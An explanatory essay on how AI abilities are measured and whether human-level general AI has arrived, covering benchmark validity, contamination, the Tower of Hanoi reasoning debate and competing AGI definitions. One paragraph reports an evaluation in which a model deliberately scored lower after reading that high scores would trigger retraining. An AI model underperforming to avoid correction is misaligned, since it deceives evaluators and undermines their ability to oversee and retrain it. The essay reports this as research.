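*Humanity's First Exam* consists of questions that researchers wrote between May and July 2026, keeping only those that at least one leading model got wrong. By November, the best model got nearly all of them right and did better than people. Todd's list from early 2026 also says that AI was weaker than human experts at original research, but by the end of the year that was no longer true in mathematics.

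Researchers keep finding new weaknesses partly because they look for them. Once models pass a test, researchers lose interest in it and write another that models fail. The list of known failures can therefore be long even while AI improves rapidly, and its length is a poor measure of how much AI still can't do.

### Superhuman and subhuman in the same job

AI systems have uneven abilities, a pattern researchers also call a "jagged frontier". A system may be superhuman at one task but lack ordinary competence at another. For example, it may prove a hard theorem but miscount the mugs in a picture, whereas we can safely assume that a person who can prove the theorem can also count the mugs.

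Within a single job, an AI system can do some tasks better than any person and others worse than most people. An estimator for a removal firm visits a home, checks what will fit through the doors, calculates a price and answers the customer's questions. An AI system could work out the price in seconds and write the quotation in a hundred languages, which no estimator can do. But it might wrongly conclude from a photo of the stairs that the sofa will fit round the corner.

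An average score can hide a weakness that keeps an AI system from finishing a job. If a job has ten equally important parts, and a system does nine of them twice as well as a person but can't do the tenth at all, its average is 180% of human performance. The job is still unfinished. A firm still gets nearly the full benefit of the system's strengths if a colleague does the tenth part, but when the system has to do the whole job alone, whether the job gets done depends on its worst skill.

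## Does an equal score show an equal ability?

Because AI systems have uneven abilities, a system can match a person's score on a test and still lack abilities that the score would indicate in the person. A low score can also mislead, because a system may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned Mandarin lacks the competence.

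Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should treat machines as they treat babies and animals, by checking whether something superficial is hiding an ability. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface, so they evidently know something about gravity and drop things because their hands are clumsy. Sometimes the check confirms that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words but never the grammar.

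An image-recognition system can score well by using a shortcut. Researchers made pictures of cats with elephant skin, and most of the neural networks they tested classified them as elephants. The networks relied on texture more than shape. This works well on ordinary photographs, where things with elephant skin are elephants, so high scores on them did not reveal the shortcut. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture did not help identify the object, the networks learned to use shape.

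Comparing mistakes can show whether a person and a system with equal scores use different methods. If each gets 80% of the questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so their results will match on 68% of the questions. A match near 68% therefore suggests that their methods differ. If their results match on 95%, they find the same questions hard, which suggests that they solve them in similar ways.

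Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, each based on an experiment that changed how researchers interpreted a difference:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes that still fooled them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
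- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People recognise an object from a small piece of a picture until the piece reaches a certain size, then suddenly fail, while networks seemed to get worse gradually. But researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit networks, the networks failed just as suddenly.

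Some differences remained. On one problem about judging whether two shapes were the same, people needed six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. These were image networks from before 2020, and today's models are very different, but the advice still applies.

Researchers can also be unfair to machines by scoring them against an inflated idea of what people can do. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls this bias "anthropofabulation".

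### Construct validity

Researchers can't measure an ability such as reasoning directly, as they can height, so they have to infer it from performance on tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Models that do well on one test of an ability should also do well on other tests of it (convergent validity), and their scores should be less closely related to scores for different abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a reasoning test correlated as strongly with their vocabulary scores as with their scores on other reasoning tests, the test might mostly be measuring vocabulary.

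Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading AI conferences. Almost all had a weakness somewhere:

- About 22% did not define what they were measuring. Of those that did, nearly half used a definition that researchers dispute.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27% chose some or all of their questions because they were easy to obtain. The AIME, for example, bans calculators, so its authors pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.
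- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 32% compared models with a human baseline.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same benchmark agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, choose representative questions and explain the limits of any reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the models' errors and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

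They apply these to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. A model has to understand the text, work out what to calculate and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a mistake in any of the three. The reviewers suggest removing arithmetic from the test by asking the model for a mathematical expression and having the scoring program calculate the result. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but would want more evidence before calling it a test of logical reasoning.

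### Contamination

A model can also get a question right because the question or its answer was in the training data, which is called contamination. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on much of the internet, where people post test questions. Even without contamination, developers who spend years improving their scores on one benchmark end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular.

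To detect contamination, the people who write a benchmark can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to its files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files. They can also keep some questions secret, or write new ones later, and see whether scores fall. A fall is evidence of contamination only if the new questions are no harder, which human scores can help to establish. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although the students who took the exams did better in 2025. This suggests that the models had trained on the 2024 questions, but different students took each exam, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

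The size of the effect varies. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new questions in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on them than on the originals, but the leading models of the time hardly dropped. *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, tested models on altered questions. The best model nearly always got all four versions of a question right, so its score can't depend much on the exact wording.

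### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles to avoid contamination and to control how hard each question was. A program can generate a puzzle in any size and check every move.

Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

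The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model for each size of puzzle and counted an answer as correct only if it had no wrong moves. On all four kinds of puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around 8 disks, and the first mistake typically came within the first 50 of the 255 moves.

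Two other results seemed more surprising. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less working, although they had plenty of room to write more. And when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

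### The replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections, some stronger than others.

**Output limits.** The models could write at most about 64,000 or 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, depending on the model, and each move takes about ten. The full solution for 13 disks needs roughly 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the lower limit, and the one for 14 needs 164,000, which exceeds both. But 8 disks need only about 2,600. An earlier draft of the reply put the limit much lower, at about the number of disks where models failed, and Lawsen corrected it. The new version suggests that models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes an output that gives this reason. Stopping early would explain unfinished answers,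 but not wrong moves near the beginning.

In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple researchers counted cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three as failures, and the objection that these cases have no solution is correct.

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of typing out all 32,767 moves themselves. Most attempts succeeded, though there were only a few. This shows that the models could produce the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could have worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

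In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also answered the suggestion that long answers fail because models pick words partly at random. DeepSeek-R1 failed at 8 disks with the randomness turned off, but with it on, the model solved 18% of the 8-disk puzzles and failed at 9.

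### The re-tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered, but the model still failed at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

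The River Crossing results were very different. When the researchers used only puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, which the models Apple tested had failed to solve. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat, which has very few solutions. Apple's River Crossing result therefore came partly from a mistake in the test and partly from a weakness of particular models.

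Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a fairly small model that saw only the current position. Several copies answered, and the system accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of any other. If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the chance of accepting the right move is:

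p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row on its own. If copies of the model voted on each move until one option led by three votes, they would complete the whole task about 34% of the time. With a lead of four votes, they would complete it about 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that the copies make mistakes independently. The result isn't evidence that the models can plan, because the researchers split the task into steps. It does show that a model can be capable of every step in a task and still fail at the whole task.

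Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of the sudden failure that doesn't involve any breakdown of reasoning. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant parts of a text add up as the text gets longer. The model gives a wrong answer once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it becomes:

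accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. With an illustrative r of 0.0001, the formula gives these results:

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 500 | 4% |

The noise rate is the same in every row, but a graph of these numbers would appear to show a sudden drop. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight kinds of repetitive task with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. A good fit shows that a sudden drop in accuracy is poor evidence of a sudden loss of ability, though it doesn't prove that the explanation is right.

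Apple's Tower of Hanoi measurements therefore still hold for the models of 2025. But later results undermine the suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning, since reasoning models solved famous open problems in mathematics within eighteen months. The longest proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, was also checked by computer, so a single mistake could not ruin the rest unnoticed. The re-tests don't show how many disks today's models could manage unaided.

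### What would people score on the same puzzles?

Shojaee and colleagues did not test people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote about their results in the Guardian under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". A child can move a few wooden disks, but writing down all 255 moves for 8 disks without a mistake is a different task. Someone who averages one mistake per 200 moves would solve 8 disks only 28% of the time and 10 disks less than 1% of the time. This person's reasoning would also appear to collapse if tested by Apple's method.

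A fair comparison would give people and models the same written instructions and the same access to notes, and ask both for a list of moves without physical disks. Or both could use a board that rejects illegal moves. People would probably do much better with the board, and models might too.

Giving models and people comparable preparation can reverse a result. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, re-examined a finding that language models were worse than people at handling sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions and practice, but the models hadn't. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have been guessing on the hardest sentences at first.

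### Scores that are too low

On some tests, models can lose marks for the form of an answer. According to Bean and colleagues, 21% of benchmarks require a special output format, which can itself be difficult. They recommend testing the format separately and allowing another try. Scores also depend on the available tools. On the visual tasks that require repeated looking, models did much better when they could write programs to analyse the pictures. Because a better setup may always exist, a low score usually shows only what a system did with the help it had.

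Models may also behave differently when their input indicates a test. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication questions and a document stating that a score above 50% would lead to retraining that removed the skill. The model did worse than it did without that warning. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is giving its best answer, especially when they are testing for dangerous abilities. But the situation was artificial, and the result doesn't show that ordinary benchmark scores are too low.

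### Hinton and Marcus on understanding

Hinton and Marcus disagree about what we can infer from a model's answers. In late May 2026 Hinton said that AI companies were creating beings. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus replied a few days later that they were creating "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings". Marcus argued that consciousness is a matter of inner states, so writing what a person would write does not show that a model experiences anything. He added that the mechanisms are too different, because people learn from living in the world and models learn from text.

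Hinton had given his reasons in a 2023 television interview, which Marcus annotated with objections in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* Hinton accepted that chatbots predict the next word, but said that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". As evidence, he gave GPT-4 a riddle in which the rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 answered that only the blue rooms needed painting.

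Marcus replied that prediction doesn't require understanding. Given a sentence in Ancient Greek and a big enough collection of Greek text, he could find the most similar sentence and copy what came next without knowing any Greek. He conceded that language models do more than look things up, but pointed to silly mistakes, such as a chatbot's claim that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks.

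The Greek example is a good reply to the claim that any successful prediction requires understanding. It works less well for new problems, because no collection of text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. The mistakes were good evidence that 2023 chatbots were unreliable. But people who understand a subject also make mistakes, so a few errors don't show a complete lack of understanding.

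Much of the disagreement arises because "understand" has two meanings. In one sense, understanding something means being able to explain it, draw conclusions from it and cope when the question changes. Researchers can test for this kind of competence. In this sense, Hinton's view is now well supported in mathematics but much less so for physical situations, as the overflowing sink and the burnt egg showed.

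In the other sense, understanding involves conscious experience, and here Marcus is right that good answers aren't enough to show it. People assume that others have experiences partly because others have similar brains and bodies, and this reason doesn't apply to a language model. But that difference doesn't prove that a model has no experiences. Hinton's position in 2023 was hard to follow. He said that the systems had experiences in the same sense as people but were probably not conscious, which Marcus called a contradiction.

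Most claims that AI has reached human level don't depend on this dispute. Whether a system experiences anything doesn't affect whether its proof is valid, a client accepts its floor plan or it changes a listener's mind. Predictions about how it will do on unfamiliar tasks depend on its competence, which researchers can check by testing it on more tasks. The dispute does matter for claims that AI is a new kind of being, that it has feelings or that people owe it moral consideration. It also matters to anyone who thinks intelligence requires consciousness, because on that view no test score could show that a machine is as intelligent as a person.

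## By which definitions is human-level general AI already here?

People who leave consciousness aside and judge AI only by what it can do still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that within hours Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consultancy, agrees that Huang gave no definition but also accuses the critics of changing their criteria. Marcus helped write a definition of AGI in 2025, then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

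A short definition of general AI doesn't settle whether it is already here. Todd quotes a definition from Hinton, AI that is at least as good as people "at nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do", and concludes that current systems fall short. Four academics writing in Nature start from almost the same wording, "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but argue that AGI is already here. They disagree because the wording leaves open which people to compare AI with, which tasks count and how much a single serious weakness matters.

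### Better than people at most paid work

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Testing this would require a list of paid work, weighted by its value, and a fair comparison between AI and the people who do each job. Existing tests are much narrower. The occupations in the GDPval test account for well under half of all US wages, and OpenAI chose them because most of their tasks are digital.

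The systems of late 2026 do not meet OpenAI's definition. The best models beat professionals on most self-contained office tasks, but even Claude Fable 5.2 failed on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. OpenAI's wording also doesn't exclude physical work, which makes up much of paid work.

Todd agrees that the definition is "clearly" unmet, but he takes it to require that employers prefer AI for almost any job. The word "most" in the definition could mean as little as 51% of the work by value, and AI might reach that share long before employers preferred it for almost every job.

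Another problem with the definition is that the value of work changes once machines can do it. People used to earn a living by calculating with pen and paper. A pocket calculator outperforms all of them, but almost nobody pays for that work any more, so it no longer counts under the definition. If AI took over half of today's paid work and the price of that work collapsed, people might still do most of the work that was then valuable. A test of OpenAI's definition should therefore use a list of jobs fixed at a particular date.

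It is also a much higher standard than matching a person. Nobody outperforms other people at most jobs, so every human being would fail.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. They classify a system as narrow or general, then rate its performance against people. These are the levels, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*:

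| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, for example, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, not how it does it. They also count a system that could do a job even if no company uses it.

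The "Competent" level is harder to reach than it sounds because a system is compared with skilled adults in each field, such as translators at translation and accountants at accounting. No single person is as good as the median specialist in every field.

Morris and colleagues did not supply a fixed list of tasks, and a system's rating depends heavily on how many tasks it has to master. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of skilled adults at 70 of 100 tasks and does worse than unskilled people at the other 30. It counts as an Expert AGI if the threshold is a majority of the tasks, but doesn't qualify as Emerging if the threshold is 90.

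According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, and instead propose five levels of breadth based on how many different tasks a system masters. These levels would describe the system in the example better than a choice between "narrow" and "general", though someone would still have to list the tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the systems of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI by the DeepMind standard. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the DeepMind paper left that rating unchanged. The case for rating the best models Competent is now fairly strong. They outscore specialists on science questions, usually match or beat skilled programmers on METR's tasks and produce office documents that practitioners prefer to a professional's. The best argument against the higher rating is that they still learn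 poorly on the job, and Morris and colleagues use the ability to learn new skills, among others, to separate general systems from narrow ones.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper calls this human-level rather than "economy-level" AI because the definition compares a system with one educated person, not with everybody's combined skills. The definition excludes physical abilities.

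Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests draw on. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many kinds of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability on the list is worth ten points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
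|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage and retrieval are separate because a model can recall facts from its training and still fail to keep anything new. A storage test might involve telling the system the plot of a draft novel and asking about the ending the next day. GPT-5 got no points for any kind of storage. It lost four of the ten retrieval points because it often invented facts. It also scored zero on a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer a changing rule from feedback.

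Hendrycks and colleagues define their tests as kinds of task, with examples, rather than as a fixed dataset. Anyone can try these tasks on a system and judge the answers. This makes the definition harder to game, but two assessors could give the same system different scores.

A more basic weakness is that Hendrycks and colleagues assume a well-educated adult would score 100%. Their sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from a calculus course. Many people with degrees would miss at least one of those. A typical educated adult may therefore score well below 100%, and 57% may be closer to the human level than it looks.

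The paper does not score any model newer than GPT-5. In early 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory if it ran inside software that saved notes, but he doubted that it would reach 100%. The best models of late 2026 would surely score higher than 57%. GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning, whereas GPT-6 Astra can solve most spatial puzzles. It is still worse at them than people are, so full marks are unlikely. A system with ten points in every area except memory storage, and none there, would score 90% and still not be AGI by this definition.

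### What an average hides

Averaging ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. For example, a system that scored 70 out of 100 on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would average 63, the same as a system that scored 63 on every ability.

The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum is stricter still, because it depends only on the lowest score.

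| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 on everything | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 70 on nine, 0 on memory | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 on nine, 1 on memory | 63.1 | 46 | 1 |
| 70 on nine, 30 on memory | 66 | 64 | 30 |

The first two systems tie on the mean, but the even system scores much higher on the other measures. If the uneven system's memory score rises to 30, it overtakes the even one on both the mean and the geometric mean but still loses on the minimum. The third row shows a flaw in the geometric mean. A single point for memory, which might be a lucky guess, raises the result from zero to 46.

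Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts these methods on a single scale. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalized mean is:

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero, and the minimum as p becomes increasingly negative. Fourati applied it to an earlier version of the scores above, in which GPT-5 averaged 58. GPT-5's result fell to 50 at p = 0.5, to 16 for the geometric mean and to zero at p = −0.5. GPT-4's fell from 27 to 16 and then to zero.

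GPT-5's score of 16 is not very meaningful. A true geometric mean would be zero because its memory score is zero, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had replaced them with 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39.

Fourati proposes averaging the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He argues that these figures are more realistic because they are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning tests. That is weak support, since a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. He has a better reason for penalising weaknesses, which is that abilities depend on each other. A system that cannot store what it learns will be worse at many jobs that also need reasoning.

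But human cases make a strict rule harder to defend as a definition of intelligence. Some people with brain damage can't form lasting new memories but can still hold a conversation and solve problems. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to such patients and says he would not deny them general intelligence. A rule that takes the lowest score across abilities would give these patients a zero. That makes it a poor measure of intelligence, though it is a sensible measure of whether somebody can do a demanding job alone.

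### A profile instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the averaging problem by reporting each ability separately. Their 2026 proposal has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system's profile shows how it ranks against educated adults on each faculty.

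The tests should be private, and an independent group should check the results. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and would accept any method of remembering things. An AI that keeps good notes could therefore do well on memory tests even if its connection strengths never change.

They do not say which profile would count as AGI, but they describe what different profiles would mean. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample on each, and is likely to do well in many real situations.

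Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is probably higher. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, and everyone else would have at least one "significant weakness" by this standard.

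Burnell and colleagues did not publish a profile for any real system, and they say that good tests are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. A profile of today's best models would probably show them far above the median on reasoning and knowledge but below it on some parts of perception and learning. Those weaknesses might not show in the ten results, depending on how researchers combined the tests within each faculty. A good overall score for perception, for instance, could hide poor spatial vision.

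Several of the same researchers propose measuring and reporting the gap between a model's strengths and weaknesses, partly because users who see expert work on one task may wrongly trust the model on another (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*).

### The argument that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, published their case in Nature in February 2026. It goes roughly as follows, according to Johnson and Daily Nous:

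1. General intelligence means doing well in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. It has no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. People have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't.
2. No person is perfect or can do everything. A standard that demanded either would exclude all of humanity. General intelligence also doesn't need to work like a brain or exceed what people can do.
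3. We judge whether other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest includes ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The middle one includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest consists of revolutionary discoveries, which we don't demand of people. Leading models have reached the lower two.
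5. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

The evidence for the fourth step has become stronger since February, when AI could not reach the highest tier. By November, AI had disproved two famous conjectures and, with a mathematician's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Very few people have done anything comparable, whether or not these results count as revolutionary.

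Chen and his co-authors also reply to the objection that language models lack bodies, noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models need far more examples than children do, but the co-authors argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. To critics who object that models rarely act without instructions, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked. Their definition is far from OpenAI's on this point, because an oracle that knew everything would be intelligent without being a "highly autonomous" system.

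### Must general intelligence include what almost everyone can do?

The second step of the argument is right that perfection and universal mastery are unreasonable requirements, since nobody can do everything. But a definition could still set a minimum standard. It could demand the abilities that nearly all adults share while allowing a system to be ignorant of law or chemistry, just as a driving test can require every driver to use the brakes without requiring them to know every road.

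Todd's objection is of this kind. He wrote early in 2026 that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost everyone at others:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to redecorate a bathroom
- navigating by sight, whether on some simple websites or with a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, for example when it runs a vending machine
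- knowing how confident to be in its own statements.

He added that leading models couldn't beat children at Pokémon, a video game that takes days to finish. Some of these examples may already be out of date, because the time horizons METR measures grow about tenfold a year. But tests from the second half of 2026 support the general point. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was far worse than people at working out what a picture implies.

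Chen and his co-authors could answer that no single gap is decisive. An octopus can control eight arms independently and people can't, but nobody calls people less intelligent for that. Blind people and people with amnesia also lack abilities that most adults have. This is a good reply to anyone who says that one ability is essential. It is less convincing for a system with several such gaps, since each human example involves someone who lacks one ability but has most of the others.

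The philosopher Daniel Story points out another difficulty with their definition on Daily Nous. It measures AI by the cognitive tasks that people can do, yet when critics mention tasks that involve moving and acting in the physical world, Chen and his co-authors call this a bias towards humans. They could stop using people as the standard and say only that AI has a broad, non-human kind of general intelligence, which the evidence supports well. But they claim in their title that AI has human-level intelligence, which requires a comparison with people, and by that measure their case is incomplete.

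### Is behaviour enough evidence?

Most published criticism targets the third step, that we should judge machines by what they do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the classic counterexample on Daily Nous. In principle, a large enough table could list a good reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up the replies would behave intelligently without being intelligent.

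This proves that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. It doesn't show that any existing system does, because such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin knows this, and also makes the more practical point that a quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not if you know that somebody has filled the shop with convincing fakes. Developers train language models on human writing, so sounding human is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than it would be in an alien. That is a good reason to judge models less by their conversation and more by how they handle problems whose answers nobody had written down.

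In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We know that a model adjusts itself statistically to predict the next token, and Vannacci says this explains its behaviour without any need for intelligence, whereas we have no such explanation for people. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

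No machine that people understood could pass that test. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would fail it too, though they would be just as clever. Prediction also describes how developers train a model, and leaves out what the model has learned to do in order to predict well. Bergen himself says that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities arose.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a broader case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Nature also published a shorter version. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened it to success on benchmarks. They add that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, even new photographs, but this doesn't mean that they can reason about people.

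Their best example is an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources. Language models often gave the same ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. This weakness matches Todd's remark about confidence. But the researchers found it by looking at more of the models' behaviour, so the experiment is a reason to test models more widely. It doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

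Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down AI's mathematical proofs, because some of the problems were obscure and the models mostly recombined known techniques. That was reasonable for the minor problems they had in mind, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years, but this is weak evidence that AI lacks ability, because companies can be slow to use a capable system.

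*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) raises the related objection that benchmark gains don't show that a system has the structure general intelligence needs, because benchmarks cover only some of the requirements. Benchmarks do have these gaps, as Burnell and colleagues also found. But it is much harder to establish whether a particular structure is necessary, since people are the only agreed example of general intelligence.

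### What Hassabis and LeCun think is missing

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade and thought this might take one or two more breakthroughs. He wanted systems that learn continuously and from a few examples, remember for longer, and reason and plan better.

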